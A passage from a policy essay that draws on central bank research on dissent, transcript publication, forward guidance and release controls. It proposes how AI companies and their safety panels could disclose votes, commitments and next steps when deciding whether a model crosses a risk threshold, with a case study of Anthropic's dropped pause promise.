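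*Predicting Bank of England's asset purchase decisions with MPC voting records* reports a similar pattern for the Bank's programme of buying assets to support the economy. Minority votes for larger purchases raised the chance of an increase at the next meeting, while minority votes for a higher interest rate made further purchases less likely. Members who lost a vote often held a position that the committee later adopted. If safety panels behave the same way, a minority vote that a model has crossed a threshold would be a useful warning about the next model, and defenders could start preparing before the panel's verdict changed.

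In the United States, by contrast, *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2019) found that dissent had no measurable effect on investors' expectations of future interest rates but did affect share prices. The paper studied 131 Federal Reserve announcements between March 2002 and January 2018, 59 of which included at least one dissent. In the half hour around an announcement, the S&P 500 fell by an average of 0.225% if anyone had dissented and rose by an average of 0.157% if the vote was unanimous. Before March 2002, when the Federal Reserve published votes only weeks later, share price movements around announcements did not differ significantly between meetings with and without dissent.

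Madeira and Madeira could not explain the fall. They ruled out surprises in the rate itself, the 2008 financial crisis, the wording of the statements and changes in volatility. The average drop is small, but an AI company's shares might react more, because they depend more on a single model than the whole stock market does on one vote. The study also suggests that members have an unhealthy reason to keep quiet, because they know dissent can unsettle investors.

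Votes at the Federal Reserve probably predict less because members dissent only when they feel strongly. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that once two members had dissented, the rest customarily went along with the chair. No meeting between February 1994 and October 2007 had more than two dissenters, so a vote of ten to two could have hidden wider opposition.

Meade compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. Voting members objected aloud to the chairman's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but formally dissented only 7.5% of the time. (The 11.8% figure is Meade's later correction of the 28% in the original article.) Members who had no vote that year objected 19.3% of the time. Meade suggests that members may have kept small disagreements out of the vote to protect the institution, to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress,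 or because they hoped speaking up would influence the next meeting.

An AI safety panel could easily develop the same habits, so a count of formal dissents will tend to understate how divided its members are. Asking members for written estimates before the chair speaks would capture more of the disagreement.

### What happens when members know the public will read their words

The Federal Reserve had taped its committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward and that no other record survived. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the rule to new ones. Economists could then compare what the same people said when they thought the discussion was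 private with what they said when they knew it was not.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed an interest rate and the other members responded before the vote. After the 1993 change, members were less likely to object aloud, even when the study controlled for the state of the economy and inflation forecasts. The rate of dissent in formal votes, which the Federal Reserve had published both before and after the change, was unaffected. The votes are a useful check because members who had simply come to agree with Greenspan more often should have dissented less there too.

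In a later summary, Meade and Stasavage suggested that openness may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate policy. Greenspan had predicted a similar effect, telling Congress that members would not share "half-thought-through" ideas if the public might read them.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts by topic, and followed 19 members who served both before and after the change. In the part of the meeting where members debated the interest rate, each member asked 29% fewer questions after the change, spoke 16% fewer times, used 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers. The meetings had become a series of prepared speeches. Some of the drop in short remarks may only reflect the light editing of transcripts that the Federal Reserve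 began after 1993.

Many other things changed in the 1990s, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with veterans. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, publicity led newer members to cite more figures and raise a wider range of topics than veterans did, which suggests they prepared more carefully. In the debate on the interest rate, newer members asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were slightly less likely to use the language of dissent. The result on dissent is fragile, because when Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison using Meade and Stasavage's measure of spoken dissent, the difference between newer members and veterans was too small to rule out chance.

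To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. They concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But influence over the chairman's topics is only a rough guide to influence over his decisions.

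*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates whether the recommendations themselves improved. It uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate how well informed each member was, how far each leaned towards higher or lower rates, and how much each cared about reputation. It then calculates how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without publicity.

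When members expected publication, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among the governors in Washington and 4 points among the presidents of the regional banks. Yet members gave the right recommendation more often overall. Publication improved recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms. The overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings to look competent and impartial. The model also estimates which policy was right, so this is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

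Together, the studies give good evidence that publishing transcripts makes debate stiffer and some evidence that it makes members prepare better. They do not show that a quieter committee makes worse decisions. An AI company executive who wants to launch a product might argue more carefully about a threshold if the public would eventually read the argument.

### The Warsh compromise

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, whether it should publish transcripts of its Monetary Policy Committee's meetings. His report, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014), drew on recordings of meetings and interviews with every current member. The committee met over two days. On the first, members questioned one another and tried out ideas. On the second, each member in turn explained how they would vote.

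Warsh recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, because by that day members had mostly made up their minds and should answer for their choices. He recommended that it neither record nor transcribe the first day, because members needed to be able to try out an idea and drop it. The minutes would still summarise the first day's main arguments. The Bank would publish named votes and a short explanation as soon as possible after the meeting.

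The Bank chose to publish its transcripts after eight years, and The Independent reported that the first were due in March 2023. Warsh has since become chairman of the Federal Reserve, which still records both days of its meetings. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade told Hays that Warsh might bring the same idea to the Fed, though Meade was not sure its debates needed fixing.

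A safety panel could divide its meetings in the same way, with an open discussion of the evidence followed by a recorded judgement from each member. But an AI company has much more reason than a central bank to leave discussions unrecorded, since a transcript could become evidence in a lawsuit. Members could also make the real decision during the unrecorded discussion, or in private conversations beforehand. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning.

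Written judgements would reduce both problems. Each member could submit a probability and a main reason before and after the discussion, and the panel would keep both versions. Nobody would have to defend a passing remark years later. If the model later caused harm, investigators could still see who had been worried and whether the discussion had changed their minds.

The delay is eight years, even though models go out of date within one or two, because it mainly protects panel members, whose careers last longer. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed how they spoke even with publication five years away, so a two-year delay would probably put more pressure on a safety panel. If the public needs to know sooner, the panel can publish votes and reasons on the day of the decision and keep the longer delay for the individual written judgements.

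### What AI companies do now

No AI developer appears to have published a vote on a threshold determination, or a dissent by a named decision-maker.

Two officers make the decision at Anthropic, so there are few votes to record. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the internal criticism of each Risk Report, but the policy does not require the company to publish it. Readers of the final report therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers were broadly satisfied or several thought the central argument was wrong.

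Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is the nearest thing to a published vote, although it was evidence for the decision, not a vote on it. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested the model had crossed the threshold. If a panel's chair follows up only with dissenters, the panel will drift towards unanimity whether or not the majority is right. A panel should publish the split in its first vote and, if members change their minds, the final split too.

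OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has enough members for them to disagree with one another, but the Astra system card did not report whether the group's recommendation on safeguards was unanimous. When a body only advises, as this one does, the most important disagreement may be between the body and the chief executive, so a notice should always state whether leadership followed the recommendation in full.

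Without an official record of dissent, outsiders learn about disagreements when people leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also explained their concerns afterward. Such accounts can be valuable, but they come late, give one side of a dispute, and rarely concern a specific determination.

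### The risks of dissenting at work

Central bankers have more protection than most employees. A full term as a Federal Reserve governor lasts 14 years, and regional presidents serve five-year terms. Even so, Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed quoted by Hansen and colleagues, thought that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed would oppose the governors more mildly. Members of OpenAI's advisory group work for a company whose chief executive can overrule them, and they may also own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a model.

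A company can retaliate against a dissenter without dismissing them, for example by leaving them out of the next review or moving them to another team, and the motive can be hard to prove. Protected channels for reporting breaches do not fully solve this problem, because a member who disagrees with a judgement is usually not alleging that anyone broke a rule.

Keeping the votes secret creates a different risk, because a leaked list of names would tell the public who dissented but not why, and the dissenter may not be free to explain. Publishing only a count doesn't fully protect dissenters either. On a panel of five, colleagues will probably work out who cast the one vote against, particularly if that person argued for that position in meetings.

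A bare count can also mislead readers about the direction of the disagreement. "Two members dissented" could mean they thought the verdict was too cautious or not cautious enough. At the Federal Reserve, 47 of the 59 meetings with dissent after March 2002 included a vote for tighter policy, and 14 included one for easier policy. Regular readers could often guess the direction from that pattern, but no such pattern exists yet for AI companies.

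### Formats for an employee panel and an independent board

An employee panel should publish how many members voted each way, the range of members' estimates, and a short minority statement without names. The minority should write the statement itself, because the majority would tend to choose the minority's weaker arguments. Members should be free to sign it. If the panel is so small that the vote count would reveal how someone voted, it can publish just the range and the statement.

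The names of dissenting members should go directly to the independent board, not through the chief executive. If the company later tried to dismiss or reassign one of them, the board would know that the person had dissented and could ask for an explanation first. This would make quiet retaliation harder, though dissent would still carry risk.

An independent board should publish named votes and signed reasons on the day it makes a threshold determination. Its members do not depend on the chief executive for their main income, and their role is to answer for the company's decisions from outside management. Directors may object that a board normally speaks with one voice and that a public split could unsettle investors or encourage lawsuits. The board could address much of that objection by publishing named votes only for threshold determinations and keeping ordinary business private.

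Independence will not remove the pressure to conform. Iaryczower and colleagues found that governors, despite their long terms, cared more about their reputations than regional presidents did, and that disagreement among governors fell further after 1993. Hansen and colleagues' results grew stronger when they excluded the governors, which suggests that the presidents were the more sensitive group. Since the findings conflict on who needs more protection, a board should also collect written judgements before its members discuss the case.

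When two officers make the determination, as at Anthropic, the notice can state whether both agreed. It can also include the internal reviewers' strongest criticism and the officers' reply.

For an employee panel of nine, the entry in the notice might read: "Seven members thought the model had probably not crossed the threshold, and two thought it probably had. Estimates of the chance that it had crossed ranged from 2% to 60%, with a middle estimate of 6%. Because the middle estimate is above our 5% cutoff, we are treating the model as having crossed. The two members who thought it probably had crossed believe the laboratory trial was too short to show what a patient user could achieve. The chief executive accepted the panel's recommendation in full." The panel should agree on everything except the last sentence before the chief executive sees the text, so that nobody can later soften the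 minority's argument.

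## Saying what will happen next

A minority vote gives readers only a hint of what a body may decide later. The body can also tell them directly what it expects to do. A security team that learns a model may have crossed a cyber threshold will want to know when testing will end, whether the company might release the model before then, and what the company will do if the tests confirm that the model crossed the threshold.

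Forward guidance is a central bank's public statements about its own likely future decisions. Central banks relied on it heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates were near zero and there was little room to cut them further. Its record is mixed, and in June 2026 the Federal Reserve largely stopped giving it. AI companies have had similar trouble with statements about what they will do, most visibly Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a promise to pause.

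### Forecasts and promises

In January 2012 the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that readers could take this in two ways. The Fed might have been forecasting that the economy would stay weak, in which case it would keep the rate low as usual. Or it might have been promising to keep the rate low even if the economy recovered sooner. A firm deciding whether to build a factory would see the forecast as bad news and the promise as good news.

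The paper called the forecast "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and the promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so he could not follow the Sirens. Charles Evans, one of its authors, attended the Fed's meetings as president of the Chicago Fed, but the paper used only public information and treated the meaning of "late 2014" as an open question.

A determination notice can easily create the same confusion. "We plan to keep this model in testing until March" might mean the tests will take that long, or it might mean the company will not release the model earlier even if the tests go well. Drafters can avoid this by writing "we expect" for a forecast and "we will" for a promise, and not using "plan", "aim" or "intend" for either.

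Readers also treat guidance as a clue to what the body knows. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher interest rates between 1994 and 2007, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts and raised their inflation forecasts, even though higher rates normally slow an economy. The forecasters apparently concluded that the Fed had seen signs of strength they had missed. Similarly, a company that promises stricter safeguards for its next model may lead readers to think it already knows the model is dangerous. If the company has no evidence of that, it should say so in the notice.

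### Why people doubt costly promises

A company's promise changes what people do now, but the company has to keep it later, after it has had most of the benefit. Suppose a company promises in January to delay any model that crosses a threshold until suitable safeguards are ready, and customers and regulators trust it more all spring. In September a model crosses the threshold. Breaking the promise can't undo the benefit of that earlier trust, so the company only has to compare what it would lose by delaying with what it would lose by being seen to break its word.

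Let D be the cost of each week of delay, w the number of weeks, and R the cost of breaking the promise, in lost trust and any legal penalties. A company that looks only at its own costs keeps the promise if:

w × D < R

The table uses a cost of $50 million a week and a cost of $300 million for breaking the promise.

| Length of delay | Cost of keeping the promise | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $100 million | Keep it |
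| 6 weeks | $300 million | No difference |
| 26 weeks | $1.3 billion | Break it |

Outsiders can make this calculation in January. If they think the safeguards could take six months, they will doubt the promise from the start, even if the executives who made it are sincere. A promise to delay for up to four weeks is less impressive but much easier to believe.

A company can also make the promise harder to break, or give the decision to someone else. Campbell and colleagues note that central banks have only their reputations to hold them to their promises. AI companies are slightly more constrained, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They can amend those frameworks, but they must publish their reasons. A company could go further by giving an independent board sole power to end a delay.

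### What happened when central banks tried it

In 2011 Evans proposed that the Fed keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Fed adopted a version of this in December 2012. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5%, and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with an unemployment threshold of 7%.

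| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment at the announcement | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | Around mid-2015 | In about three years |
| When published figures first fell below it | May 2014 | April 2014 |
| First increase in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

Both banks had promised not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold, but had made no promise to raise them afterwards. Many people nevertheless expected rates to rise once unemployment reached it, so when figures published in January 2014 put British unemployment at 7.1%, the guidance seemed to imply an early increase. The Bank replaced the guidance in February with a broader description of spare capacity in the economy, and the Fed dropped its own unemployment threshold in March. The MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable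 boyfriend" that year, although it had kept its promise. The Bank next changed rates in August 2016, when it cut them.

The Bank had chosen unemployment as a sign of how much the economy could grow without causing inflation. Unemployment then fell quickly while output per worker stayed weak, so it reached the threshold without the recovery that was supposed to accompany it. AI companies should expect this problem often, because models can come to score highly on a benchmark within months. A company that promises to act when a model scores 80% may soon have to act on a score that no longer means much, or explain why it won't.

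The Bank had handled its escape clause better. Its promise would lapse if forecast inflation reached 2.5%, if the public's inflation expectations became unstable, or if low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not contain. A separate committee, responsible for financial stability, would judge the last condition, so the committee setting interest rates could not invoke it simply because the promise had become inconvenient.

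A forecast can cause trouble even when it is conditional. In spring 2013 the Federal Reserve was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to support the economy. On 22 May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might slow the purchases within its next few meetings if the economy continued to improve. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 2% to almost 3% by early September. Investors had concluded that interest rates would also rise sooner, although the Fed had not changed its guidance on rates. The Fed then surprised investors in September by leaving its purchases unchanged, and began to slow them only in December.

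A company that announces it may relax one safeguard should expect readers to assume that others will follow. It can use one sentence to list the safeguards that will stay in place.

Researchers have found that specific guidance can work. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) estimates that in the first years after the crisis, the Fed would have done better by following a rule than by giving the guidance it did. After the Fed began naming dates, its promises from late 2011 onward appear to have helped the economy and moved inflation closer to target. These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody can test directly.

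Guidance that covers only a short period can be worse than none. *Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly bond yields in several countries reacted to economic news under different kinds of central bank guidance. Investors who trust a bank's guidance should react less to news, and yields generally did react less when there was guidance. But when a bank gave a date only a short way ahead, yields reacted more than they did without guidance.

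They explained this with a model in which investors learn from market prices. Guidance makes investors rely less on their own information, so prices reflect less of it. Very precise guidance more than makes up for the loss, but slightly informative guidance may not. A company's statement that "we expect to finish testing in the coming weeks" could have a similar effect if defenders stop making their own assessments and wait for the result. The comparison is loose, because no market price shows what defenders collectively believe about a model.

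### The Federal Reserve stops giving guidance

Warsh became the Fed's chairman in May 2026. After his first meeting, in June, the Fed cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and removed every hint about its next move (Rugaber, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's decision to drop forward guidance*). Warsh also left his forecast out of the chart of Fed policymakers' interest rate forecasts.

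Warsh has two main arguments against guidance. Before taking office, he told senators that it makes officials feel bound by outdated forecasts, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh wants to rewire Fed communications*. He also thinks it deprives the Fed of information, because market prices can't show policymakers what investors think of the economy if investors merely repeat the Fed's own view. The model in Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues' study gives this second argument some support, as does the earlier warning by Morris and colleagues about a central bank hearing its own opinion repeated in the markets.

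The Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* reports a survey of finance academics on whether much less guidance would improve the working of financial markets during Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by respondents' confidence, 12% agreed, 31% were uncertain and 56% disagreed, including 3% who disagreed strongly. Some of those who were uncertain thought guidance had worked badly in the 2020s, when the economy was harder to predict.

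Many of the critics wanted Warsh to explain the Fed's reaction function, meaning how it would respond to different kinds of news, rather than bring back forecasts. David Andolfatto, a former Fed economist, told Rugaber that he agreed with dropping guidance, "but you have to replace it with a contingency plan". Loretta Mester, an economist on the Clark Center's panel, argued that unless investors know how policy depends on the economy, Warsh will learn little from the prices he wants to read. Adam Posen, who heads a Washington economics institute, raised a different objection in Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics*. He argued that a body avoids accountability for its mistakes if it leaves no record of what it expected.

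Markets have been unsettled since the change. On the day of the June decision, the ten-year yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% and the S&P 500 fell by 1.2%. By late July a sell-off had pushed some long-term yields to their highest since the financial crisis (Brettell, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh faces cruel summer as bond yields spike*). Warsh acknowledged that month that his limited guidance might have contributed to higher market rates, but said a more nimble Fed was worth it (Campbell, 2026, *Warsh welcomes yield spikes as 'change for the better'*).

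It is unclear how much the silence contributed. Inflation was 3.7% in late August, well above the Fed's 2% target, and a war in the Middle East was affecting energy prices. Commentators also disagree about what moved the bond market. *The hawk Fed Chair who broke the bond market?* (Calhoun, 2026) linked September's sell-off to Warsh's tough stance on inflation, while *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?* (Brooks, 2026) argued that stress in the bond market had driven Warsh's changes of tone. One market strategist told Rugaber that mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a percentage point higher without guidance, but that was a guess made in the first week.

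The Fed has also found it hard to stay silent. In an August speech, Warsh set out six principles and said the Fed had "work to do" on inflation. Central Banking's *Warsh declines to outline Fed's reaction function* reported that he had rejected calls to explain how the Fed would respond to news, whereas Clark Center's *Clearer communications* (2026) described the same principles as an attempt to explain this. Analysts at the bank ING thought his words "smacked of forward guidance", according to Semafor's *Fed chair Warsh's Jackson Hole speech eases investor fears* (2026). Investors raised the odds of a rate increase in September, and the Fed did raise rates that month.

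If a company gives no guidance on a model, outsiders will similarly look for clues in job adverts, leaks and remarks by staff. They may also have longer to speculate, because an AI decision body may go many months between determinations, with no set calendar. From 2028 the Fed will vote on interest rates six times a year instead of eight, and William English, a former senior Fed official, warned in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter".

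Warsh's argument is stronger against predicting decisions than against explaining what they depend on. Before the 2008 crisis, investors learned the Fed's habits by watching it. Campbell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007, the interest rate that investors expected a year ahead typically differed by only 0.09 percentage points from what a simple rule implied. AI companies have made too few determinations to be that predictable, so they have to state in writing what their decisions depend on.

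### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, was based on conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not build them in time, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

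The promise always had exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how they grew. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

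In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but it had no convincing evidence that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial did not settle the matter.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt wider action, and US politics had instead turned towards competition and growth.
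- **It could not meet the higher requirements alone.** The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the change, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

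An AI company judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold, so the more drastic the action it has promised to take if they do, the less outsiders can trust its finding that they haven't. Central banks did not face this problem with their unemployment thresholds, because a separate statistics office measures unemployment.

### What replaced it

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". One is to develop, by January 2027, internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outside researchers it pays do. The company says it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. In April, it reported that it had met two fairly modest goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

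Karnofsky, who is defending his own reform, argues that achievable goals motivate a company more than impossible ones. His example is the protection against biological and chemical misuse that Anthropic introduced in 2025, which he believes would have been weaker without the old policy. He says staff worked on it because leadership had publicly adopted an achievable goal. But the old policy still included the threat of a pause when staff did that work, so the example cannot show that goals work as well without the threat.

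Anthropic also retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to contain catastrophic risk when it has a clear lead. It also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models as needed until it does. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

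Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Zvi considered this the most likely situation in his detailed critique of the new policy. In cases its promises do not cover, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing", which is a forecast rather than a promise. It also decides for itself whether each promise's conditions hold, and expects to often lack the information to be sure.

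Promises of this kind can also lead to inaction. If two companies each promise to be careful once the other has proved that it is, both can do nothing without breaking their promises. To prevent this, one of them has to act first, or an outsider has to confirm what each has done.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Two critics of Anthropic, Zvi and Oliver Habryka, have said that people relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argued that breaking it would make future cooperation between companies and governments harder. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had also publicly rebuked a sceptic, replying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

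Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy. Hubinger says he was explaining where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

The text supports the defenders, but it did give the impression the critics describe. Few readers check the exceptions, and a company that uses the word "commit" for something it can revise at will is asking for more trust than it has earned. The episode also fits what we would expect of promises that are hard to keep. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is partly why the change worried them less than others.

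Even some critics thought Anthropic was right to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable but insisted that Anthropic should still answer for breaking it. Zvi gave the company credit for announcing the change before a model made it necessary. A body that can no longer keep a promise should likewise announce the change before a determination begins, because a change made partway through will look like an attempt to avoid the result.

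Williams and Freund came to view the new policy fairly favourably, mainly because it requires more disclosure. They also warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the disclosure.

### What a company can promise

A company can safely promise an action if it controls the action, knows roughly the most it could cost, and can let outsiders check that it happened. It should present everything else as a forecast.

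| Next step | Promise or forecast? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an update by a certain date | Promise | It costs little, and anyone can check |
| Run a named test, or offer an institute access | Promise | The company controls whether the test happens, though not the result |
| Keep existing safeguards until a stated condition is met | Promise | They are already running, so their cost is known |
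| Delay a release for a fixed period | Promise | The cost has a limit |
| Finish a new safeguard by a certain date | Forecast, with a promise to report on that date | Research can fail |
| Pause for as long as the risk is too high | Forecast, unless an outside body can enforce it | The cost has no limit |
| Find that the next model has or has not crossed | Forecast | A promise would prejudge the evidence |
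| Respond to what competitors or governments do | Forecast, unless the notice names the event and the response | The company may not learn of the event in time |

Small promises are useful because outsiders can see whether the company keeps them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and readers could see that the lapse was minor because the deadline was specific.

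A delay is the hardest of these actions to promise well. A fixed delay may end before the safeguards are ready, and readers may then assume that the model is safe. The notice should describe the delay as a minimum and explain that release also depends on a separate decision about the remaining risk. The two central banks failed to make this distinction clear with their unemployment thresholds.

### A format for next steps

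A conditional commitment in a notice needs six parts.

| Part | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that outsiders could recognise, and whether it requires the action or merely permits it | Readers mistake a minimum condition for a date |
| Action | What the company will do, for how long, and what will stay the same | Readers assume that other policies are changing too |
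| Who confirms it | A named person or body that does not bear the cost of the action | The company avoids the action by denying the trigger |
| Deadline | The time allowed between the trigger and the action | The company can postpone the action without admitting a breach |
| Escape clause | When the promise lapses, who can decide that it has, and how soon the public will know | The company finds an exception after the fact |
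| Next review | A date on which the body will report, even if nothing has changed | Silence becomes impossible to interpret |

The escape clause needs the most care, because a broad one can cancel the promise. If readers think there is a 70% chance that a competitor will give the company grounds to use the clause, they can count on the promised action at most 30% of the time. But a promise with no exceptions may force a company to do something harmful or abandon the whole framework.

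METR proposed a reasonable compromise when it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, in a passage Karnofsky quotes. A clause would let a company continue if competitors' progress made stopping pointless, but the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording required more evidence than a company may have, since it may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The company could still disclose that it was using the clause and admit that it could not show its model was safe.

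Forecasts need less structure. The body should give a probability or a range of dates, and the evidence most likely to change it. It should also repeat the forecast in each notice, even if only to confirm it, so that readers can tell whether the body deliberately changed the forecast or just forgot about it.

A statement of next steps for a model that may have crossed a cyber threshold might read: "We will publish a second notice by 15 March, whether or not testing is complete. If any test before then shows that the model can break into a fully hardened network without human help, we will delay its release by at least 60 days, starting within 24 hours. Our board's safety committee will decide whether a test has shown this. The committee can shorten the delay only if defenders need the model to fix flaws that attackers are already using, and we will publish its reasons within three days. All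 current safeguards will stay in place during testing. We think there is about a 70% chance that we will release the model by the end of April, and we will update this forecast on 15 March."

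## Timing the release and handling market reactions

A body that has promised a notice by 15 March still has to choose the hour and decide whether to tell anyone before the public. An investor who learns of a determination an hour early can profit at other investors' expense. A hospital's security team could use that hour to prepare, but an attacker could use it too. Central banks have tried for decades to keep early news from investors. They have much less experience warning people who need to defend themselves, so a decision body can use only part of their procedure.

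### How central banks control a release

The Federal Reserve announces its meeting dates long in advance and publishes its statement at 2 p.m. Washington time on the last day of each meeting, so that everyone can read it at the same time. Under a long-standing Fed rule, officials also observe a quiet period from the second Saturday before a meeting through the Thursday after it, during which they do not speak publicly about the economy or interest rates.

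Officials could also profit from what they know. In 2021, reports that the presidents of two of its regional banks had traded shares embarrassed the Fed, and it tightened its rules the next year. Senior officials can no longer buy shares in individual companies. They must give 45 days' notice before buying or selling other investments, such as funds, and hold them for at least a year. The rate-setting committee also has a written programme for protecting its information, which it amended at its first meeting of 2004 (Federal Reserve, 2004).

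Controls on early disclosure sometimes fail. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, told a private dinner in London that the bank would buy more bonds than usual in May and June. The guests included hedge fund managers. The bank did not publish the speech until the next morning, a delay it blamed on an internal error, and the euro then fell.

*Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle* (Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2019) found signs of more regular leaks. Since 1994, US shares had earned their entire extra return over safe government bills in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6, counting from each Fed meeting. The paper linked this pattern to internal meetings of the Fed's governors and concluded that officials' informal contacts with journalists and financial firms had carried news to the market. This evidence is circumstantial, since a pattern in share prices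 cannot show who told what to whom. But individual leaks certainly happen. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 after admitting that he had not ended a 2012 call in which an analyst raised confidential information.

A safety panel can easily copy most of these controls. It needs a list of everyone who knows an unpublished finding, a ban on trading until the notice is out, and a quiet period that begins when testing produces a serious result. The quiet period should cover technical staff as well as executives. Axios reported that earlier in the week of the first Astra notice, members of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its research to improve security. There is no evidence that they were hinting at Astra, but a quiet period would have prevented any speculation that they were.

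### What investors respond to

Investors react to the difference between what they expected and what they learn. In December 1994 the Fed left its rate unchanged when most investors expected an increase, and short-term interest rates moved as if it had announced a cut of almost a quarter of a percentage point.

The wording of an announcement can affect markets more than the decision itself. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) found that surprises about the current interest rate alone could not explain how markets reacted to the Federal Reserve's announcements. Markets also reacted to surprises about future rates, which came mostly from the Fed's statements. The statements affected longer-term government bond yields much more than the rate decisions did.

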